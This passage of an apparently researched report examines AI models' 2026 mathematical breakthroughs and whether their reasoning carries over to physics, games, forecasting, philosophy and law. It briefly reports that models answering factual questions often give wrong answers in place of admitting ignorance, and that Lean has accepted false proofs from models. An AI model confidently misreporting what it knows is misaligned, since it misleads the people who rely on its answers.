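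Success was probably uneven between fields too. Xiaolei Wu, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, looked at the group theory results and found almost all the major open problems in his field among them. This suggests a much higher success rate in his field than the 9% overall, but the gap may be smaller than it appears, because Wu was thinking of major problems and OpenAI's list may have included many minor ones.

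A fairer test would choose the problems in advance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a published list of open problems on which each model gets four attempts, with the same limit on its output each time. A program checks any solution and a mathematician then confirms it. Failures are as visible as successes. However, the list can include only problems whose answers an ordinary program can check. Litt pointed out that whole areas of algebraic geometry contain no such problems, so the list leaves out some of the mathematics where he thought models were weakest.

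#### How many of the results are right?

By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research mathematics, and 17 faulty proofs is not many for results on 372 problems. But people could not have read hundreds of papers in four days, so this was an early count.

Lean rules out errors of reasoning in the 42% of cases where it checked the whole proof. Someone still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem, and nobody had done so for the whole collection when Leech and colleagues wrote. This is easy for the zeta-function result, because the statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition from Lean's library. Some results also depend on others in the same release. For example, the model showed that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers by addition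 and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other new results, so an error in either would undermine it.

### Work other than proof

The October release tested only part of a mathematician's job, because people had already written down the problems. Nicholas Williams, also in Proofs and Prompts, says that mathematicians must also work out what the good conjectures are. Finding conjectures and proving them can be quite separate activities. Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to state but took more than 350 years to prove, while a good conjecture may be hard to think of but have a short proof.

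#### Choosing problems and making definitions

In January Litt said he had not yet seen AI produce an interesting new definition, a worthwhile question, a newly conjectured phenomenon, or a theory. When he asked models for ideas about deep open problems, the answers were almost always nonsense. *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026) shows that he held much the same view in September, after conceding his bet. He thought models could combine known techniques and search enormous spaces, but still struggled with intuition, theory building and finding the right questions.

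One reason may be that models can't learn about a new object the way mathematicians do, by playing with it, working out examples and gradually developing a sense of how it behaves. Litt's example is a new kind of space that Peter Scholze is developing. A model could read Scholze's paper, but in Litt's experience it could not then get to know the object by working with it. This ability is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence as learning efficiently from little experience, and its absence in models is the strongest reason to doubt that success at proofs implies general reasoning. But most of the evidence that models lack it is one mathematician's experience with models that are now out of date.

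The October results weaken part of Litt's case, because proofs sometimes require new objects too. One paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike those researchers in the area normally use (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). Roman Sauer, in Proofs and Prompts, recognised one of his own favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems and called both solutions "deeply creative".

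These reactions don't fit a system that only tries standard ideas until it gets lucky. The new code could be what Gowers was waiting for, but he also wanted methods that come to seem natural with hindsight, and Moshkovitz still thought there might be a proof using a more natural code. The zeta-function proof, by contrast, suggests a system that works with standard ideas. It is undoubtedly important, but according to the paper, its main contribution was to make two existing methods compatible.

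#### Building theory

Judging a theory takes time because its value depends on how much other people use it. Litt suggests waiting five years and counting the new results that depend on an idea. The zeta-function result has started well by that measure. Four other papers in OpenAI's release cite it, and outside researchers have begun to build on it. But using a theorem is different from adopting a new way of thinking, and no mathematician quoted here credits AI with founding a theory.

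#### Explaining

In October, mathematicians complained most about the papers' explanations. Wilton found that the papers varied wildly in quality and expected checking and digesting the ones he cared about to take months. Moshkovitz said that the Unique Games paper was impossible to read without AI help. The paper cited earlier work without explaining why known obstacles did not apply, and many of its citations were irrelevant. OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases.

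This matters to Litt because he regards understanding as the real aim and a proof as a test of it. A correct proof that nobody can follow settles a question but gives people little they can use elsewhere. The proof checker Lean can verify that such a proof is correct, but not whether it explains anything.

Models may be able to explain even though these papers are badly written. When Moshkovitz asked Astra to state the key properties of one part of the Unique Games proof, it gave reasonable answers by combining claims from all over the paper. The papers may be hard to read partly because OpenAI focused on solving problems and put less effort into the writing.

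## Do the models that solve open problems also reason well outside mathematics?

In August 2026 an internal version of OpenAI's Astra solved ten open problems, and in September the company released a model from the same family, GPT-6 Astra. The released model is nearly perfect at research calculations in theoretical physics, and with the right software it learns unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do. It is only slightly better than its predecessor in biology, and in office work it improved greatly on some tests but got worse on another. Outsiders can't tell whether its mathematical and other abilities have a common source, because the leading companies disclose little about how they train their models.

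### Olympiad gold in ordinary language

In July 2025, a year after AlphaProof's silver medal, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gave the International Mathematical Olympiad problems to a language model that wrote its proofs in words. Both models solved the first five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. OpenAI's model read the official problem statements, used no tools or internet access, and had the same time as the contestants, two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof had needed two or three days for each problem it solved, and people had to translate the problems into Lean.

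The olympiad's coordinators marked Google's proofs. OpenAI hired former medallists to mark its proofs, and the three who marked each one had to agree on the score. The mathematician Terence Tao objected that such results are hard to compare unless the companies fix their conditions in advance. He pointed out that a team of students would also do better if all six worked on each problem together and their leader submitted only the best solution. OpenAI's system may have had a similar advantage. Noam Brown, one of the three researchers behind it, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that it used parallel computing with "a multi-agent component", but he would not describe the technique. That makes it harder to compare the model with a contestant, but it has little bearing on whether the model was narrow.

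Neither model solved problem 6, a combinatorics problem. AlphaProof had failed on both combinatorics problems the year before. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, thinks that combinatorics often takes a leap of insight, while models are better at problems that break into many smaller steps. These systems were built in very different ways, so the difficulty may lie more in the subject than in the training, although three problems are very little evidence.

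### A general method, a general model and a general ability

Jerry Tworek, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that they had done very little work specific to the olympiad and "just keep training general models". "General" can describe a training method, a model or an ability, and one does not guarantee the others. AlphaProof was trained with a version of the method used to master chess and Go, but it can play neither game. A chatbot accepts tasks in every subject, even if it does them badly.

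| System | Could its training method teach other skills? | Does it accept tasks in other subjects? | Does it do them well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Yes, a related method taught chess and Go | No | No |
| Mistral-7B after training on short mathematical solutions | Yes | Yes | Mostly a little worse than before |
| OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model | Yes, according to OpenAI | Yes, according to OpenAI | OpenAI gave no results at the time |
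| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Yes | Often, but unevenly |

OpenAI's claim is strongest for the method. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards depends on a quick automatic check, but an olympiad proof can run to several pages and take an expert hours to mark. Wei told Sequoia Capital that the team's early excitement came from progress on such hard-to-verify tasks. He also said they had avoided Lean because people can approach much more of the world with informal reasoning than they can formalise. A method that works without an automatic check might also teach a model to plan a project or give legal advice. But success with proofs is only a step toward those tasks, because experts who study a proof for long enough will agree on whether it is right, which often isn't so for a plan.

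The claim was weakest when applied to the model's ability. The psychologist Gary Marcus noted at the time that people assumed, without direct evidence, that the new model was far more general than Google's 2024 system. In the interview, Sonya Huang of Sequoia asked whether being great at competition mathematics makes a model great at everything else. Wei replied that the team had been developing general techniques for reinforcement learning and hoped to use them to improve models in other subjects. Brown added that building the result into OpenAI's other models would take time. Both answers were about what the method might do later, although they could simply have said yes if the training had already made this model much better at everything.

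### What the companies have disclosed about training

Brown also wrote that the team's progress on general reasoning had "involved collecting, curating, and training on high-quality math data", and that this data would go into future models too. Google DeepMind gave its model, a version of Gemini Deep Think, extra reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data. It also gave the model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and added general hints about olympiad problems to its instructions. When they announced their results, neither company said what share of the training was mathematical, how it had scored proofs during training, or whether the model had improved in other subjects.

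OpenAI similarly said that its solution to the unit distance problem, one of the famous results that Gowers discusses, came from a general-purpose reasoning model. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the company said it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at that problem. A feature in Nature attributes many advances to systems based on general-purpose models "without any special mathematical training".

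These statements rule out a system like AlphaProof, but the models could still have had a lot of practice at mathematics. Suppose a company trains two copies of a model by the same method, spending 90% of the reinforcement learning on mathematics for one and 10% for the other. Both would be general-purpose models, but the first could easily develop an unusual strength in mathematics that the second lacks. Brown's remark shows that mathematical data was part of what OpenAI calls work on general reasoning. Nobody outside the company knows how much was used, so outsiders can't tell how much of the models' ability came from a broad improvement and how much came from practice at mathematics.

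### The theorems of 2026

The ten problems that OpenAI reported solving in August had been open for at least a decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the company released Lean proofs of all ten with no gaps. Willison notes that OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem.

The next result took far more computing. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Millennium Prize problem asks whether the speed of a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that begins at rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up, while the fluid's total energy stays finite.

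About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, stronger than GPT-6 Astra, found the proof in September, about 88 hours after OpenAI started the first agents. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send each other messages. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. Just over a year earlier, Wei had called the Millennium problems "still very far away". He reasoned that an olympiad problem takes a strong student about an hour and a half, a research result takes about 1,500 hours, and a Millennium problem takes whole careers.

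OpenAI's staff steered the search but did not supply the proof. They asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to prove that the smoothness can break down. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution as a starting point. Later, the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The agents' success is therefore evidence that they could find and carry out a very long argument, but weaker evidence that they could have decided for themselves which problem deserved the effort. OpenAI did not say in its announcement what it had trained the model on. It used the same internal model for the October release.

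Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November, six weeks after OpenAI's partial result about the zeros of the zeta function. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several proof-checking programs.

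The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most famous of the results, but it tells us the least about what a model can do alone. Torres's *No. 035* (2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's own account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt, in August, when a member of its staff asked a research version of Claude to try the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a known bound on the share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis.

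The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does help answer one doubt, which is that a company trying thousands of problems may solve only those that happen to suit its model, and some of these may be famous by chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues that this can't explain the result, because people had named the hypothesis in advance as the problem to watch. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as concluding that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". This is again a claim about a method. It doesn't cover tasks without a definite test, and it would be true even if a company had to train a model separately for each task.

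### Physics, biology and office work

OpenAI's two mathematics announcements give no scores in other subjects for the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. GPT-6 Astra is the best available substitute, since an internal version of it solved the August problems.

Astra's most impressive result outside pure mathematics is in theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested it on 50 research calculations whose answers nobody had published, so it could not have memorised them. A typical calculation would take a world expert up to about a day. Astra got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers were initially marked wrong, until the researchers found that the errors were in the human solutions.

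Even allowing for luck with only 50 problems, Astra's true success rate is very likely above 89%. But theoretical physics is about as close to mathematics as another subject can be, and someone had already chosen each question and stated it precisely enough to have one answer. A right answer also doesn't guarantee a sound derivation, as the judges in *The Open Proof Corpus* found with o3's mathematics. The result shows that Astra's mathematical ability extends to a neighbouring science. A test of whether it can choose the right simplifying assumptions for a messy physical system would be better evidence of general reasoning.

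OpenAI published scores for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in many other kinds of work:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath's hardest tier | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Scientific work with command-line tools | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| Automating business tasks | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Data science | 30.5% | 40.9% |
| Design | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| Medicinal chemistry | 47.4% | 49.3% |
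| Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Transcribing printed string quartets (out of 1) | 0.19 | 0.84 |

Scores for reading sheet music rose enormously, though the task has little to do with proving theorems, while scores in the life sciences hardly changed. The gains therefore don't depend on how close a subject is to mathematics. The tests differ in difficulty, so the gains are only roughly comparable, but improvement in a single ability would not obviously produce this pattern, whereas separate training for different tasks might. OpenAI says that Astra received "targeted training for professional environments", so some of its improvement in office work probably came from that training rather than from better mathematics.

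Independent tests of office work gave mixed results. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher than Sol on long projects with thousands of source files, but about 45 points lower on a set of tasks from 44 occupations. By the standard formula for converting Elo gaps to win rates, Astra's work would beat Sol's about 63% of the time on the long projects and 44% of the time on the occupational tasks. The lower score may reflect effort more than ability, because Astra took an average of 24 turns per task and Sol took 45.

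In 2025, OpenAI's olympiad model could not solve problem 6 and said that it had no answer. Wei called this kind of self-knowledge an early sign of progress, but it was slow to appear outside mathematics. Artificial Analysis tests for something similar by asking factual questions and recording how often a model that doesn't know the answer gives a wrong one instead of saying so. A year after the olympiad, the rate was still 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was 51% for Astra.

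Differences in the amount of computing used also exaggerate the contrast between mathematics and other work. The successful Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion output tokens. At Astra's public price of $50 per million, that would cost $6.5 million, over two million times the average cost of a physics answer. A fair comparison would give a team of agents a similar budget for a scientific report or a building design. Nobody has tried this yet, so part of the apparent gap may only reflect where companies chose to use their computing power.

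### Unfamiliar games as a natural experiment

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. It fits Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning much better than written exams do. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored under 1% (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Language models had by then reached olympiad gold and helped to solve some of Erdős's problems, so mathematics at that level does not seem to require the ability to learn new games.

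Scores then rose quickly. In the table, "adapted" means software that suits OpenAI's models better than the standard test software:

| Model | Standard software | Adapted software |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models in March 2026 | under 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | – |

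GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example here of a model that is much stronger at mathematics than at the games. It solved 83.0% of FrontierMath's hardest problems but scored 7.8% on the games. Claude Opus 5 solved fewer of the problems (73.2%) but scored nearly four times as high on the games. So among models of about the same generation, being better at mathematics did not mean being better at learning a new game.

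The low scores may exaggerate the weakness, because the standard software didn't preserve the model's reasoning between requests, as the adapted software did for Astra. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also have trouble working out the rules. OpenAI says it changed only two settings, to better match how people use the model, and that neither change was aimed at ARC-AGI-3. Sol might have done much better with the same changes, but they can hardly explain the whole difference between the models, because Astra scored eight times as high as Sol even with the standard software.

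#### Did general ability catch up?

Either the models became better at learning in general, or their developers trained them for this kind of test. Small games are well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can generate thousands of them and detect automatically when the player has won. After enough practice on such games, the next one would be more familiar to a model than to a person. By Chollet's definition, the model's score would then partly measure practice.

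Success on an earlier benchmark in the same series, ARC-AGI-2, did not carry over to the games. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles that were meant to be new to every model, and OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on them in May 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 92.5%, which looked like strong evidence that it could solve unfamiliar problems, but it then scored 7.8% on the games. Skill at the games might likewise not carry over to other kinds of unfamiliar problems.

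There is also evidence that Astra learned faster. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted by OpenAI, said that it beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels, so it was not winning by trying random moves until something worked. But efficient play could also come from practice on similar games, just as an experienced chess player picks up a variant of chess quickly.

A better check is a test that is new in a different way and that the developer could not have prepared for. In late November, Artificial Analysis published one in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot, a Unitree G1. The model gets five practice attempts at each of ten household and industrial tasks and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It is then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of the 100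 scenes.

The test came out after the model, so OpenAI is very unlikely to have trained it on these particular tasks, although it may have used other robot simulations. The model had only five practice attempts, and its weights did not change between practice and test, so it could keep what it learned only in its notes and code. The humanoid test still favours a model's strengths, because success depends partly on writing good programs, which is one of the skills most closely tied to mathematics. A simulated room is also simpler than a real one, and Astra still failed in 39 scenes.

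Together, the game and robot results make it likely that the newest models have become better at learning new tasks, not only at one benchmark. They don't show that mathematics caused the improvement. Models were already strong at mathematics at least several months earlier, when they had little skill at unfamiliar games. This is good evidence that a general-purpose model can be strong at mathematics without being good at learning new tasks, at least up to the level of Sol. The evidence is less clear for the most famous theorems. The August solutions came from a relative of GPT-6 Astra, which was already fairly good at the games, and the stronger model behind the Navier–Stokes result has no game score to compare.

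### Did text prediction improve too?

Another way to tell a broad improvement from practice at mathematics is to look at a model before any reinforcement learning. At that stage it has only learned to predict text. The standard measure of how well it does so is its loss:

loss = average of −ln(*p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model gives one correct token a probability of 50% and another 80%, the losses are 0.69 and 0.22, and the average is 0.46. A lower loss means better prediction. Practice at mathematics problems after pretraining can't have lowered the loss, because the loss is measured before that practice.

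OpenAI published its record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, used that record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. This is surprising because improvement normally slows. If each tenfold increase in computing lowered the loss by a tenth, for example, the loss would go from 1.00 to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73, with each drop smaller than the last. The faster fall suggests that OpenAI found better ways to pretrain its models or greatly increased the computing it used.

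Text prediction began to improve faster in the same year that OpenAI's models started solving famous problems, so reinforcement learning on mathematics was probably not the only reason the models solved them. A better pretrained model would also help explain why Astra improved at so many kinds of work at once.

But the test text was OpenAI's own code. Private code is useful for testing because a model is unlikely to have seen it on the web. However, code is also among the kinds of text closest to mathematics, and in the experiments on small models, programming was the subject that benefited most reliably from mathematical training. If OpenAI had added more code and mathematics to its pretraining text, the loss on code would fall and the model might solve more open problems in mathematics, without understanding medicine or contracts any better. Measuring the loss on novels, court judgments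 and medical notes would show whether the improvement extended beyond code and mathematics.

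## Why does mathematics advance first, and do other abilities follow?

AI probably advanced first in mathematics because programs can easily check proofs and developers can generate unlimited practice problems. Its other abilities are also improving quickly, including some that are hard to check, such as forecasting and judging philosophical arguments. Commentators disagree about whether all of them will reach an expert's level. The evidence is weakest for the ability to choose which questions to study.

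### Five possible causes

The most common explanation is that mathematical work is easy to check. Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify* credits Jason Wei, then at OpenAI, with the "verifier's law" that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt. If, hypothetically, a program could mark 1,000 proofs for $1 and a lawyer charged $100 to mark one memo, the same budget would buy 100,000 times as many rewards for proofs as for memos.

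A checker also helps after training. Suppose a model's attempts at a proof succeed 1% of the time. In 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, and Lean will identify it. Without a checker, the model has to guess which of its 300 arguments is right.

Developers can also generate as many mathematics problems for training as they can pay for. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry each trained on tens of millions of machine-made problems. Nobody can produce realistic company mergers or court cases in such numbers, because their outcomes depend on real people.

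A mathematical problem is also usually self-contained. Its statement specifies exactly what counts as a solution, and the methods for solving it are in published work. By contrast, the tasks that Hong and colleagues took from Epoch AI's own work required models to gather context first, as Epoch's staff have to.

Mathematics may also advance first because models see a great deal of it in pretraining. Mathematicians have published problems with worked solutions for centuries. Yang and colleagues suspected that this exposure was why practice at almost any kind of reasoning improved their model's mathematics. The last possible cause is that companies have spent more on mathematics than on other subjects.

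### Telling the causes apart

Programming has also advanced quickly, and it shares most of these advantages. Developers can use automatic tests to reward correct programs, the web has vast amounts of code, and the leading companies invest heavily in programming. Its progress therefore fits several of the explanations equally well.

The proof assistant Lean checks every step of a proof, while a set of tests covers only some of the ways people might use a program. Real software also depends on existing code and on what its users want. If mathematics advances first mainly because its problems are self-contained and its proofs can be checked completely, models should do much better on short programs with thorough tests than on changes to large projects, even if AI developers invest equally in both.

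Comparing companies helps distinguish the effect of investment from that of easy checking. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was ahead of its general level in mathematics, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of its own in software engineering. Easy checking can't explain this difference, because both companies can check proofs and run tests. Different priorities probably explain it, but they account for only a few index points. Companies may also choose their priorities partly by what is easy to check, which makes the two causes hard to separate.

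Other tasks have some of the advantages and lack others:

| Task | Cheap, reliable check | Endless practice | Self-contained | Large written record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Programming | Partly | Yes | Often not | Yes |
| A strategy video game | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judging philosophical arguments | No | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Forecasting world events | Yes, but late | No | No | Yes |
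| Legal work | Partly | No | No | Yes |

Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. People have written far less about this game than about mathematics, so rapid progress doesn't seem to need a vast literature. The game offers both easily checked results and unlimited practice, so we can't tell from it which mattered more.

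### The case that other abilities will lag

The philosopher Toby Ord holds that gains on verifiable tasks carry over only partly to other tasks, where performance may level off lower. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a reason to expect this in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (2026). A robot can get years of walking practice in a few hours of simulation and then walk in the real world. This works because the floor doesn't react to the robot. Hammering a nail is much harder to simulate because the program has to model the forces between hand and hammer, and a small error in that model can teach the robot a technique that fails with a real hammer.

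Lee thinks that in mathematics, programming and Go, the training environment follows the same rules as the real task. Most office work is different, he argues, because it involves other people, and nobody can simulate them well. He therefore doubts that AI will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028.

Lee describes the use of Lean, an automatic proof checker, as a key step in mathematics. But OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model achieved a gold-medal score without it, so a perfect automatic checker was not essential, at least at that level.

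Jay Kruer argues in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* that theorems are the best possible case for AI. The statement of a famous theorem is already an exact specification, and mathematicians have examined it for decades. In most other work, somebody has to write the specification, which can take more work than doing the job. Kruer's example is processor design, where a typical project has about three engineers specifying and checking for every one designing. The alternative to writing a specification is human review, which is slow and misses errors. Even Lean, a program that checks proofs, has had bugs that made it accept false proofs from models.

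Part of this argument is about trust. A firm that can't check a model's work can't safely leave the model to do it alone, even if models become very capable. Kruer also claims that models generalise well only to tasks close to those they trained on. The laboratory experiments on transfer count against the strongest form of that claim, since training on rule-based puzzles made a small model better at olympiad mathematics.

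### Todd's reply

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that the critics confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. He argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on these tasks but take longer, and that models also carry over skills from easier-to-check tasks. He accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

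*9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* similarly argues against treating hard-to-verify tasks as a single category. A forecast is easy to check, but only after the event. Testing a new way to train AI takes an expensive experiment, a problem that money could solve. Experts may never agree about an argument in philosophy, however much money is spent.

The difference between a lower level and a slower rate is easy to see with two invented lines, where 100 is the level of a leading expert:

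mathematics = 60 + 10 × years

other work = 40 + 10 × years

Other work starts 20 points behind and stays 20 points behind, but it reaches every level exactly two years after mathematics. If it gained only five points a year, the delay would grow. It would reach 60 four years after mathematics did, and 80 six years after. A third possibility is that it rises toward a ceiling of 80, closing half the remaining distance every two years:

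| Year | Mathematics | Other work, same rate | Other work, slower rate | Other work, ceiling of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| 4 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| 6 | 120 | 100 | 70 | 75 |

A single test in year 0 can't distinguish between the three futures. By year 2 the slower rate is visible, but work that will reach expert level in year 6 still scores the same as work that never will. Rapid recent progress therefore supports Todd's view over the view that only verifiable tasks are improving, but it doesn't rule out Ord's ceiling.

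Some of Todd's evidence measures how much people use AI rather than how well it performs. He notes that spending on AI for law roughly tripled in 2026 and that about 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated. Both figures could rise because AI is cheap. Test scores are better evidence, but Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* points out that automatic grading restricts benchmarks to clean, closed tasks. Any test of "unverifiable" work needs some way to verify it, so the tests probably cover the easier part of that work.

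### Forecasting: answers that arrive late

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals won. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the results so far:

| Period | Bots' score against professionals |
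|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

In mid-2025, the trend in the first four scores suggested that the bots were falling further behind, but less than a year later they had almost caught up. The improvement is too large to be chance, because the 95% intervals in *FutureEval spring results* do not overlap. They run from −28.6 to −11.4 for April–June 2025 and from −4.9 to 2.4 for spring 2026.

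The best individual human forecasters still do better than the bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. But the gap has nearly closed, even though forecasting lacks most of the advantages of mathematics. The answers take weeks or months to arrive, and the questions depend on events outside the problem statement.

The questions may still be easier than those decision-makers care about. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on another benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that some of that benchmark's questions could be settled from a database, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters have no such data for unprecedented political crises.

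### Philosophy: answers that experts dispute

Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, tests how well models judge arguments about questions with no agreed answer. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the main benchmark, LMCA, which contains 560 short texts defending a position in philosophy, decision theory or AI risk, and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rated how good each argument was, and the model rates the same arguments. Epoch AI explains that the score is the correlation between the two sets of ratings, multiplied by 100. Because human ratings are inconsistent, even an ideal judge would score about 85.

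LMCA makes up 60% of the full index. A test of whether a model's beliefs are consistent and a set of multiple-choice questions on decision theory make up 20% each. A model fails on consistency if, for example, it assigns a higher probability to two claims both being true than to one of them being true. The highest realistic score is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, and scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024.

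Different parts of the index support each side of the dispute. Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the multiple-choice questions right, while the best scores on LMCA were well below 85. Models came closest to perfect scores on questions with definite answers, as the critics would expect. But LMCA scores were also rising, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that those scores will approach the ceiling around August 2027. Todd expects models to match experts in the first half of 2028.

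LMCA is a narrow test of philosophical ability. Cooper rated nearly all the arguments, so a high score mostly means agreeing with one researcher. It also tests only how well a model judges arguments, which is different from thinking of them. Good judgement could still help with training, because a model that rates arguments well can supply the rewards that philosophy otherwise lacks. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that simple fine-tuning can bring out this ability, and proposes using it to build reward models.

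### Law: a checklist in place of a proof checker

Harvey, a company that makes AI for law firms, has built a benchmark of 1,250 legal tasks. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes one task about a fictional $458 million takeover. The model gets a short instruction and a folder of documents, some irrelevant. It must find the contract clauses that a change of owner would trigger and write a memo on the risks. A checklist of 57 criteria covers the facts, conclusions and recommendations, and the model passes only if it meets all of them.

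In November 2026 Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reported results on 120 private tasks:

| Model | Criteria met | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% |
| Meta's Muse Wonder Full | 96.1% | 23.3% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 16.3% |

Harvey's experts wrote about 60 criteria per task. If a model had a 96.3% chance of meeting each one independently, it would meet all 60, and so pass, on about 10% of tasks (0.963⁶⁰). At 99%, it would pass 55%. Gemini does better than 10% because its mistakes cluster in certain tasks. A low pass rate can come from a couple of mistakes per task, and a small improvement in accuracy could raise it sharply. One error also ruins a mathematical proof, but Lean will detect it while the model is still working.

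Todd cites this benchmark as evidence of fast progress, since GPT-5.4 passed no tasks in March and GPT-6.2 passed about 16% in November. But Vals AI warns that scores from the old and new versions are not comparable. Harvey had removed 17 criteria that no model could have met, any one of which made a task impossible to pass. It is fairer to compare scores on the new version alone, where GPT-6 Astra, released in September, passed 7.1% of tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 16.3%. That is still fast progress, although with only 120 tasks, some of the difference could be luck.

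General progress doesn't automatically bring legal skill. Claude Fable 5.2 set the record on Epoch AI's general index in November but passed only 5.0% of these tasks, behind 36 other models. Training on legal work does seem to help. Grupen and colleagues note that developers can use each criterion as a reward in training. Morano (2026), in *GLM-5.1 Trained Into Top Legal AI Model, Outperforms GPT-5.5*, reports that further training raised one model from 85.3% to 91.3% of criteria met. This fits Todd's view that verifiability is a matter of degree. The 75,000 criteria that experts had to write for 1,250 tasks also fit Kruer's point about cost.

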